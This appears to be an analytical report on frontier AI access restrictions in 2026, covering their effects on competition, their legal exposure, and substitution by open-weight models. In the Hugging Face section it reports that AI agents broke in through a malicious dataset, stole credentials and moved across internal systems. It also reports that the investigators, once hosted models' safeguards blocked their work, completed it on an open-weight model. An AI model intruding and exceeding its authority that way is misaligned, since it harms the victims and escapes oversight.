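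### Calls to pace development

In September 2026, heads of leading companies began to call for a slower race. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

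Three days before Amodei's essay, Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The requirements would apply only to the few well-funded labs that build the most capable systems. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI argued that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules.

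Both companies would benefit from a joint slowdown if the race resembles the first example, in which each firm earns $50 million more when both wait. Their safety concerns may still be sincere, but a joint delay could be good for developers and bad for everyone else. Suppose the disaster in the example would do $6 billion of damage instead of $9 billion, and the developer still pays $4.5 billion of it. If both firms wait, their combined profit rises by $100 million, but society is $400 million worse off because consumers have to wait longer to use the product. This is why competition authorities usually object when rivals agree to delay their products. Independent evidence about the size of the danger would help show whether a delay is justified or merely profitable.

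Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to slow down alone. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. In Qi's model, voluntary commitments work only if other firms can see when someone breaks them and respond.

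A release date is easy to see, so rivals could check whether a developer was keeping a promise to delay sales. Training and internal use are much harder to observe. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies could help if the evaluators can see how much computing goes into training and which models the staff are using, and can report a broken promise without the company's permission.

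## Which companies gain and lose when access is limited?

Companies with early access to a restricted model gain time to fix their own software, and the security firms among them can also sell this service to clients. Excluded companies usually waited days or weeks for a general model of similar strength, but months for the cyber functions. The public evidence is mainly complaints, waiting times and a few test scores. No public study measures the customers or revenue that any company lost because it was excluded.

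### Customers that compete with one another

JPMorganChase was the only bank among Anthropic's listed launch partners for Project Glasswing. In *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026) cited a single source who said that some banks without access had questioned whether JPMorgan received an advantage. The source expected someone to raise the matter with the US Treasury. JPMorgan declined to comment.

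JPMorgan's lead over other large American banks was short. Within two weeks of the launch, the chief executives of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had told analysts that their banks had Mythos Preview. Another source said that Citigroup was testing it. Bank of America had reportedly been a member from the start, although Anthropic had not named it, so JPMorgan may never have had a lead over that bank. Smaller and foreign banks had a better reason to complain than the large American ones.

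A bank with access to the model can fix flaws in its systems before criminals have a similar tool. This probably doesn't win it many customers, because few people compare banks' software before opening an account. The benefit is hard to measure because it consists of failed attacks, which outsiders rarely hear about.

Competitors also share some of the benefit. If JPMorgan finds a flaw in an open-source program that every bank uses, the repair protects all of them, whereas a flaw in its private code concerns only JPMorgan. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reported that Anthropic had allowed partners to share their findings with regulators, other companies in their industry, open-source maintainers and the public. An excluded bank could learn from those findings but couldn't scan its own private code with the model.

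Software companies compete on security more directly. Singh, writing in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago, gives the example of Google, which could use Mythos Preview to secure its browser while competitors could not. Those competitors would be more exposed to attack once the public could use the model. Mozilla also used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox, which weakens the example, but the argument may hold for smaller software companies that Anthropic did not pick. Singh also found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure, and noted that Meta and Oracle were missing from the list.

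### Security companies

CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Broadcom were launch partners. Early access let them protect their own products and learn how to use the model before their customers asked for it. Singh points out that smaller security firms did not get the same chance.

The best evidence on the size of the technical advantage is Anthropic's test on published flaws. A security firm limited to Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off would have missed roughly eight more flaws in every hundred than a firm with Mythos 5.2. It might lose some contracts but could still offer a useful service. The gap could be larger for flaws that nobody has found yet.

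The advantage also shrank as Anthropic and OpenAI let more security firms build the restricted models into their products. By October, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offered OpenAI's Daybreak cyber models too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Google just made an unexpected AI deal*. Buyers presumably still need approval, but when many vendors sell services built on the same model, none of them can charge much extra for it.

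Vendors also face competition from the developer. Anthropic sells code scans directly through Claude Security, so a vendor that relies on Mythos is buying it from a competitor. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes this conflict across the industry and reports that each major model provider has an explicit policy that lets it cut off competing app developers.

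A large vendor can protect itself by building an alternative. On 18 November, Palo Alto Networks announced that it was buying Applied Compute, a startup whose platform lets businesses train and run their own models, for $4.5 billion (Inc. Russia). It planned to combine the platform with its security systems. A small security firm could not afford a purchase of that size. There is no public evidence that the terms of Project Glasswing influenced the deal.

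None of this measures whether access increased a vendor's sales. Analysts could compare new contracts at firms with and without access, before and after April 2026. Anthropic first chose large, successful vendors, which might have grown faster anyway, so analysts would have to adjust for that.

### Foreign firms and governments

The June directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic said it could not reliably comply with such a rule, so American customers lost the models as well.

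The initial US-only release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later did separate American companies from foreign ones. OpenAI's first partners were all based in the United States, but their overseas employees could use the models too, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. For 13 days, the London office of an American partner could therefore use GPT-5.6 Sol while a British competitor could not.

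European banks waited longer for Mythos Preview. In April, several senior banking and regulatory sources told Reuters they knew of no European financial institution with access, and Anthropic did not expand the programme to more than 15 countries until 2 June. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said everyone was trying to get access but he thought it right to limit it for now.

Foreign governments differed in their ability to assess Mythos Preview. The British government's testing institute had examined it by 15 April, when ministers wrote to Anthropic that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any the institute had assessed before. Countries without such an institute had to rely on Anthropic's account.

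For foreign buyers, the possibility of another sudden withdrawal may matter more than a short wait. Suppose a company in Paris expects an American model to be worth $2 million a year more to it than the best alternative. Waiting 13 days costs it about $71,000. If a sudden withdrawal would cost it $10 million in lost work and hurried repairs, a 10% yearly chance of one costs $1 million on average, about 14 times as much. Above 20%, the company would do better with the weaker model. (These figures are invented.)

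Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar government actions could happen again and harm its reputation with customers and partners, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list possible risks in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that foreign customers have left.

RUSI expects the directive to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty", meaning models and computing that a country controls itself. It cites a European Commission package to support home-grown AI and a British group, including the defence company BAE Systems, that plans to build a sovereign frontier model. Both projects must have been in preparation before June, so the directive probably didn't cause them but gave their supporters a better argument. RUSI doubts that most countries can become fully independent.

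### Smaller AI developers

Smaller developers complained that they had no part in shaping the August framework, while the largest companies did. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. But *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites other sources who said that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the White House meeting that day. Both articles rely on anonymous sources. The government probably included some small developers, but most were not there.

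A government review takes up a larger share of a small company's budget because much of the cost does not depend on the company's size. A developer has to provide a high-security environment, log who uses the model and pay lawyers. If that cost $3 million, it would add 0.15% to the cost of a $2 billion model and 6% to the cost of a $50 million one. The benchmark is also classified, so a small developer may have no employee with the security clearance to discuss its own model's results.

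Delay hurts companies more when they are short of money. A startup that spends $10 million a month and has $60 million in the bank would use up nearly a quarter of its savings during a 30-day review and a 13-day partner stage. The spending would barely affect Anthropic, although Anthropic would lose far more in sales than the startup.

Most small developers avoid these costs because the framework does not cover their models, but a growing developer's costs could jump when it first crosses the threshold. In the example above, the review and delay together would cost the startup about $17 million, so it might prefer to release a slightly weaker model that stays below the threshold.

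Developers of open-weight models disagree about whether being outside the framework helps them. Nolan reports one view that companies trying to catch up will face fewer obstacles, and another that customers may turn to "government-approved" closed models. Some of these developers did not know whether they could submit a model. Adam Thierer, of the think tank R Street, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both views Nolan reports are predictions. Evidence that customers had begun to require a government review in their contracts would support the second.

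Privacy law provides better evidence. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj compare strict AI safety rules to the European Union's data protection regulation, which other researchers found had increased concentration among companies that provide web services. They think safety rules could similarly strengthen the leading AI developers. However, the European regulation is compulsory and covers companies of every size, whereas the American framework is voluntary and applies only to the strongest models.

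### Is a place on the list a scarce asset?

Azoulay and colleagues build on economist David Teece's 1986 theory of who profits from an invention. A company that invents something can profit by stopping others from copying it. If copying is easy, the profit goes to whoever controls what Teece called complementary assets, the other things needed to turn the invention into a product, such as factories, shops or a trusted brand. These assets have to be scarce for their owners to keep the profit, because if anyone could rent them at a fair price, competition would pass most of the gains on to customers.

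Patents on some insulin formulations expired more than two decades ago, so other companies could legally make them, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market because of their brands and distribution.

Azoulay and colleagues expect AI to follow a similar pattern. They think secrecy will slow competitors without keeping them out for long, and they list six complementary assets that could protect the leaders:

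- computing for training
- the capacity to serve customers
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- private training data
- the information that developers gather from users

In 2023, Meta let people apply for access to its Llama model, and someone leaked the weights online about a week later. By the end of that year, 30% of new language models from startups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. But many customers kept using closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

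The theory still fits parts of the industry in 2026. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, find that computing remains the most important bottleneck. Distribution is scarce too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings Its Frontier AI Models to Google Cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 47% of its 2025 revenue through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, according to its listing documents. That is about $2.2 billion, and cloud companies typically keep a percentage of such sales. Patience points out that Meta built a frontier model in 2026 but has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell it through.

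A place on an access list resembles these assets in some ways, because a company can't build one for itself and can't simply buy one where officials choose the customers. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) was reporting that the administration, not the developers, dictated which companies could use new models. RUSI suggests that close ties with the government can also protect developers from competitors and help them win public contracts, though it gives no figures.

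But a complementary asset has to last, and partners lose most of their advantage if everyone can buy the model a few weeks later. The table shows how long different customers waited in 2026.

| Who waited | For what | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 at most |
| Companies based outside the United States | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 |
| Paying customers outside Google's Fairwind programme | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 |
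| About 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June | Claude Mythos Preview | 56 |
| The general public | Claude Fable 5, with cyber functions blocked | 63 |
| Claude Enterprise customers | Code scans by Mythos 5 | 136 |
| The rest of Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 87 |

For office work and ordinary programming, the counter-argument looks right, because a law firm or retailer that gets a better model 13 days early has barely finished testing it when its competitors can buy it too. Security teams without early access waited much longer, and the public release did not end their wait because Fable 5 lacked the functions they wanted. They could use other models in the meantime, some of them nearly as good, which probably reduced their disadvantage.

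The advantage of a head start can also last after the restriction ends. Suppose two software companies each need 150 days to check and repair their products, and one starts 63 days before the other. The first finishes on day 150 and the second on day 213. Between those dates, only the second still has known types of flaws to repair, and by then attackers may have a similar model.

Repeated previews would make a place on the list more valuable. If the same companies got four new models a year, each 13 days early, they would be ahead for 52 days, or 14% of the year. With 63-day previews, they would be ahead for 252 days, or 69%. They could plan products around each new model while competitors were still building on the last one. So far, developers have widened their programmes over time, which makes a permanent group of insiders less likely. Such a group could form more easily under a government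 list with secret criteria and no time limit on the partner stage.

### Competition law

No competition authority appears to have announced a case about these access programmes by late November 2026, though one could be asking questions privately. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the law firm's review of that autumn's enforcement, describes American, British and European authorities pursuing pricing algorithms, companies that bundle AI with other products, and dominant digital platforms. Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026) reports that the European Commission has produced its first guidelines on the abuse of a dominant position.

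The European Commission contacted Anthropic about Mythos in April, but it did so under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which concerns risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. European competition authorities first concentrated on inputs such as computing and data, and are now showing more interest in how companies distribute AI (Perkins Coie's *The Bug* (2026)). Access programmes could fall within that interest.

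Singh makes the most detailed legal case against Project Glasswing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Singh argues that partners who exchange technical information privately might begin to coordinate in other ways, and that courts could treat the exclusion of other firms as a group boycott. To reduce the risk, Singh recommends asking the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. It issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a letter does not rule out later action.

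The boycott claim lacks public evidence that the partners, whom Anthropic announced, agreed among themselves to keep anyone out. A company that chooses its own customers is in a stronger legal position than competitors that choose them together. A developer that followed an official list could also argue that the government had made the choice. The claim about information sharing doesn't depend on who chose the partners, but it would need evidence that the partners discussed more than security.

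An excluded company could instead bring an antitrust claim against only the developer. This would be difficult in the United States, where the Supreme Court has said that even monopolists may generally choose whom they deal with (Network Law Review). One exception covers a monopolist that ends a profitable relationship with an existing customer, so a software firm that loses access would have a better argument than one that never had it. Either firm would first have to show that the developer had a monopoly, which is hard when several companies sell similar models.

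European law may be more favourable to excluded firms. Its strictest test for a refusal to supply is, broadly, whether a competitor can't do without the asset. According to Chillin'Competition's *The next frontier* (2026), a recent judgment about Google's Android Auto limits that test to cases where the dominant company developed the asset solely for its own business and a duty to share it would fundamentally change the economic model behind it. A developer that built a model to sell would probably not meet the first condition, so an excluded customer might not have to pass the strict test. The customer would still have to prove that the developer was dominant. Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, considers the legal standard for AI models uncertain and wants a strict one before authorities force developers to share.

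*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) sets out a theory of harm in which a developer that also sells its own products can profit by making competing products slightly slower, worse or more expensive to run, because some customers will switch to the developer's products. This can happen even if the developer's model is not indispensable. Restricted access could have this effect if a developer gave its own coding tool each new model a month before selling the model to competing tools. One delay might matter little, but repeated delays could persuade customers that the competitors would always be behind.

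A rule against discrimination would address this directly. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes barring model providers from discriminating unfairly in price, speed or quality, and from cutting off a customer for competing with them. Such a rule could still allow restricted tiers for dangerous functions, provided the developer applied the same published security checks to every applicant, including its competitors. In its other article, Brookings says that Congress is unlikely to pass such protections in the current political climate and that existing American law probably offers no remedy.

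## Do users switch to open-weight models when access is restricted?

Some users do, usually for a particular job that a closed model refuses to do. The clearest case is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. When hosted models blocked its requests while it was investigating a break-in in July 2026, its staff finished the work with a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines.

Use of open-weight models grew very quickly in 2026, but there is little evidence that restrictions caused much of the growth. Open-weight models are usually cheaper, and most closed models stayed on sale all year. Switching is also hardest for the functions that developers restrict, because open-weight models are further behind closed ones on cyber attacks than on general work.

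### How good the substitutes are

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by four months in early 2026, an average gap of 8 points on its index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so open-weight developers do not seem to be catching up overall.

A different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a similar result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the index, against 51 for GLM-5.2, so customers with very demanding work still had a reason to prefer a closed model.

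Open-weight models may be further behind closed ones than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. But private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may run them less well than the original developer does, so private tests could exaggerate the gap.

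The best public comparison of open-weight and frontier models on cyber attacks is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. Of the open-weight models, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

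AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model. This test is weaker evidence than the short tasks, partly because AISI can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked cyber skill or lost track of a long task. The simulated network also had nobody defending it.

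These results provide little evidence about whether open-weight models could substitute for the models that developers were restricting. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that open-weight developers might not be able to repeat the large improvement seen in those two models.

A later joint test by the British institute and CAISI, the American testing centre, compared open-weight models with newer closed ones. It included Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. The test used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the program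 on 20 of the 41 flaws, while the two Chinese models did so on none.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got those results. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. It also completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so a determined attacker could try again.

| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
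|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | Best available from January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

A model can be months behind the frontier and still be good enough for a harmful task. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, could turn these fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

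### What the substitutes cost

Open-weight models are usually cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on the comparison. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus, but DeepSeek's model completed less of the attack.

AISI's figures for short tasks are more useful because they include only tasks that both models being compared solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its own costs may have differed from these estimates. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, so they may be slightly better than their test results.

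The cheapest open-weight models would also cost less than the restricted ones for the code review described earlier, in which a security team has a model read 100 million tokens and write 10 million. The review cost $1,200 with Mythos 5.2. If every model used the same number of tokens, it would cost $184 with GLM-5.2 and $450 with Kimi K3 at Z.ai's and Moonshot's advertised prices.

Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's set of tests, compared with about 63 million for the median model. Taboga therefore compares the cost of running the whole set, which was $2,437 for Kimi K3, $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $3,753 for Opus 4.8 and $5,631 for Fable 5. Kimi K3 was the slowest model in the comparison and cost more than three times as much to run as GLM-5.2.

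Taboga concludes that Kimi K3 was a near-frontier model at a near-frontier price. By contrast, when DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, it cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. An open-weight model that costs 29% less than a closed rival gives customers a much weaker reason to switch than one that costs 96% less.

### How markets reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

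Taboga compared share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 to learn which companies investors expected to suffer. For DeepSeek R1, he measured the change between the close on 24 January and the close on 27 January 2025, because investors reacted several days after the release. For Kimi K3, he used 15 to 17 July 2026.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5% after both DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies lost the most each time. After DeepSeek R1, the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17.0%, which Taboga attributes to the fear that developers would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3, Nvidia fell 4.6%, while Zhipu AI, the listed company behind Z.ai, fell 35.1% and its Chinese competitor MiniMax fell 17.1%. Contracts that let traders bet on the future share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI fell 1.8% and 5.0%, respectively.

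This pattern suggests that investors expected Kimi K3 to take customers mainly from other Chinese laboratories. The evidence is fairly weak because Taboga did not adjust the figures for other news, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to company earnings, falling chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The Anthropic and OpenAI contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few traders can move the price.

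Taboga attributes the small losses of American developers partly to switching costs. A business that uses Claude Code has connected it to its own software, set permissions for it and built tests around its behaviour. Customers also lose their conversation history when they change provider. Banks, hospitals and law firms need a supplier they can hold to a contract, and a file of weights comes without one.

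In a study that Taboga cites, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch easily between models, from May to September 2025. Customers mostly used closed models even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that achieved about 90% of their performance. But large savings can outweigh the costs of switching. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

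### Whether buyers moved in 2026

On OpenRouter, the share of tokens handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in the week of 19 January 2026 to 23% in the week of 20 July. Weekly use of these models nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, but use of all other models grew about sixteenfold.

The fall in these companies' share of tokens probably overstates their loss of revenue. If the 2025 prices still held, 23% of the tokens would bring in about 71% of the revenue. The other 77% includes closed models from other companies as well as open-weight models. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch, since they use it to move easily between models. Its data excludes large businesses that buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider.

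The shift also doesn't isolate the effect of restricted access. It took place over six months in which Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were all generally available, and the July figure comes from the week after Kimi K3's release.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June would have been a better test of switching if Z.ai had not published GLM-5.2's weights four days later. goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026) notes that people began treating an open-weight model as frontier-class just as Anthropic's top models went offline. A user who tried GLM-5.2 that week might have done so because of the suspension or because the new model was good. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few customers needed a replacement. No published usage data appears to separate these effects.

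Daily data could help separate the effect of the suspension from that of GLM-5.2's release, because analysts could examine open-weight use from 12 to 16 June, after the suspension but before the model's weights came out. They could also compare open-weight use in the United States and elsewhere from 26 June to 9 July, when only American organisations could use GPT-5.6 Sol. If restriction drives people to open-weight models, use should have risen faster outside the United States.

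Buyers outside the United States had more reason to switch. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the industry, says they regained access to Fable 5 only around 1 July, and that Anthropic then processed requests only in the United States, with a 10% surcharge. But no large foreign buyer appears to have said publicly that it replaced Claude with an open-weight model for these reasons. Public statements from abroad have mostly been about getting access to American models, as with Deutsche Bank, or building domestic ones.

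Some governments also bar their own agencies from using Chinese alternatives. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic adopted a similar rule for state bodies that July. Taboga argues that such rules should treat hosted services differently from downloaded weights, because an organisation can run the weights on trusted machines without sending its data to China. The organisation would still need to check the model for hidden risks.

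### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in, although Hugging Face did not know that when it began to investigate. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. They left a log of more than 17,000 events.

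The security team first tried to reconstruct what had happened using frontier models behind commercial APIs. The analysis required sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own infrastructure and did in hours what it said would usually take days. Running the model there also meant that the team did not have to send the stolen credentials mentioned in the log to an outside provider.

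Other reports differ on which models refused and why. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) mentions only one model, unnamed, from a leading American company. The Stack's *For Z.ai's GLM-5.3, post-training is all you need* says the team couldn't use Anthropic's newest Claude models and attributes this to government restrictions on cyber AI. Hugging Face blamed the providers' own safeguards and did not name the providers. Its account of the cause is probably the most reliable, because its staff made the requests.

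The Hugging Face case is good evidence that blocking functions can push a legitimate user to an open-weight model. The company could buy access to the hosted models, but they refused the work, so the problem was the blocking and not a delayed release. A vetted version, such as Daybreak Blue, might have accepted the requests, but a company in the middle of an attack has no time to apply for one.

Hugging Face is an unusual customer, though. Its business is hosting open-weight models, so it gains when people use them, and it has its own chips and expert staff. A hospital in the same position may not have been able to run GLM-5.2. Hugging Face also said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it shared its feedback with the providers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive,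 Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

The lost sale was tiny, but switching would matter more if security teams began to rely on open-weight models in advance, as Hugging Face recommends. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises incident responders to test commercial models on real malicious files before an emergency and to keep a local or open-weight model ready. A team that has set one up may also use it for other work.

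### What it takes to run one

GLM-5.2 needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Z.ai Drops GLM-5.2 Weights on Hugging Face*. At a hypothetical rental price of $3 per chip per hour, a company could run it on eight chips for a day for $576. That is cheap for an emergency, if the company has staff who can set up the model.

Kimi K3 is much harder to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). Moonshot recommends a system with 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. At the same invented price, 64 chips would cost about $140,000 a month. Using its own chips would be cheaper for a company than paying Moonshot's API price only if it did more than 300 of the 100-million-token code reviews a month.

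The recommendation is not a strict minimum. Moonshot has not published one, according to Northflank, which rents out computing power. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of software for running models, gives settings for two servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. A smaller system can serve fewer users at once. Most customers would probably rent Kimi K3 by the token from a hosting company, avoiding the cost of chips but losing the privacy that Hugging Face valued.

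Licences also limit the use of open-weight models. Kimi K3's licence allows internal use, but commercial use only below certain thresholds, according to Thunder Compute. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence but added a condition for its flagship, GLM-5.3. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company that sells access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai if it and its affiliates had revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Certain other uses, including some products for end users, are exempt.

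Amazon, Google and Microsoft are far above that threshold, so they would need Z.ai's approval to sell GLM-5.3 through their clouds. Tunguz describes the trend as "open until you scale". The condition affects switching because many businesses, including many of Anthropic's customers, buy their models through those clouds. It does nothing to stop a criminal who downloads the weights, and it could help Z.ai negotiate with the big clouds, so security may not be its only purpose.

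Z.ai also staged its release of GLM-5.3. It announced the model in mid-August but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The GPT-5.6 Sol preview lasted almost exactly as long. During those two weeks, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with these models, but its own agents had just shown how much damage such skills can do.

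### Is a restricted model harder to copy?

If open-weight developers rely on distillation, restricting a model gives them less to copy and may help the closed developer keep its lead for longer. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of extracting about 16 million exchanges from Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed roughly 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Fable. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied doing so.

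Public access to Fable could have made only a limited contribution to Kimi K3. Anthropic sold Fable for three days in June and, by Tunguz's account, again from about 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot had about 18 days of public access to collect answers and train on them, which is very little for a model of that size. It could have used older Claude models for longer. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had Nvidia chips that the United States restricts for export, which, if true, would help explain the model's strength even without distillation.

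The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results support the accusation that it was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block most advanced cyber requests, so Claude's public answers would contain few examples of advanced cyber work. A model trained on them might match Claude on programming and general knowledge but fall behind on cyberattacks, as Kimi K3 did.

This is plausible, but there are other explanations. AISI found that open-weight models were already six to ten months behind on cyber skills in 2025, before Anthropic had released Fable or its new classifiers. Moonshot may also have spent less effort on cyber skills. GLM-5.3 made large gains on cyber tests, and Z.ai said it improved on GLM-5.2 only through more post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to carry out tasks. It's unclear whether Z.ai used other companies' models in that stage.

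Taboga gives two more reasons why distillation may be less powerful than it sounds. Developers can hide a model's reasoning and show customers only the conclusion, which leaves out the most useful training material. And a model that learns by imitation doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes, because it has only seen the stronger model's successful path. If a copy has a chance ε of leaving that path at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in T steps is:

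1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a copy has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it goes wrong in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. This may be another reason open-weight models did worse on long simulated attacks than on short cyber tasks. Taboga thinks the question is still open, because a copy can do well on the tests that investors and customers look at even if it fails at longer work.

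Restriction therefore probably protects the blocked functions better than the rest of the model. A preview also keeps rivals from copying a model's general abilities, but only until the developer starts selling the model.

### What substitutes do to the incentive to build

When an open-weight model arrives four months after a closed one, the closed developer has less time to charge high prices. If rivals make progress independently, a 63-day preview takes up about half of those four months. A 30-day government review and a 63-day partner stage would together take up about three quarters. If the lag is closer to eight months, as the LessWrong post suggests, the preview takes up about a quarter.

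The time open-weight models take to catch up matters less to a developer that restricts only cyber functions. It can sell everything else from the first day, and the cyber functions take longer to match. But the restricted functions earn little, and an excluded security team may find an open-weight model that is six months behind good enough.

The US framework could add to the pressure, because it reportedly does not cover open-weight models so far. An American developer could avoid the review by publishing its weights. This would rarely make sense for a company that depends on selling access. In the earlier example, a 30-day review and a 13-day partner stage would cost the developer about $690 million of the $2,400 million that the model would otherwise earn. Publishing the weights would earn more only if the developer kept more than about 70% of that $2,400 million once anyone could host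 the model.

The exemption is more valuable to a company like Meta, which doesn't depend on selling access to its models, and to a developer that already publishes its weights. Either can release a model while a closed competitor is still waiting for approval. But officials may end the exemption, so a developer can't count on it when planning a model that takes a year to build.

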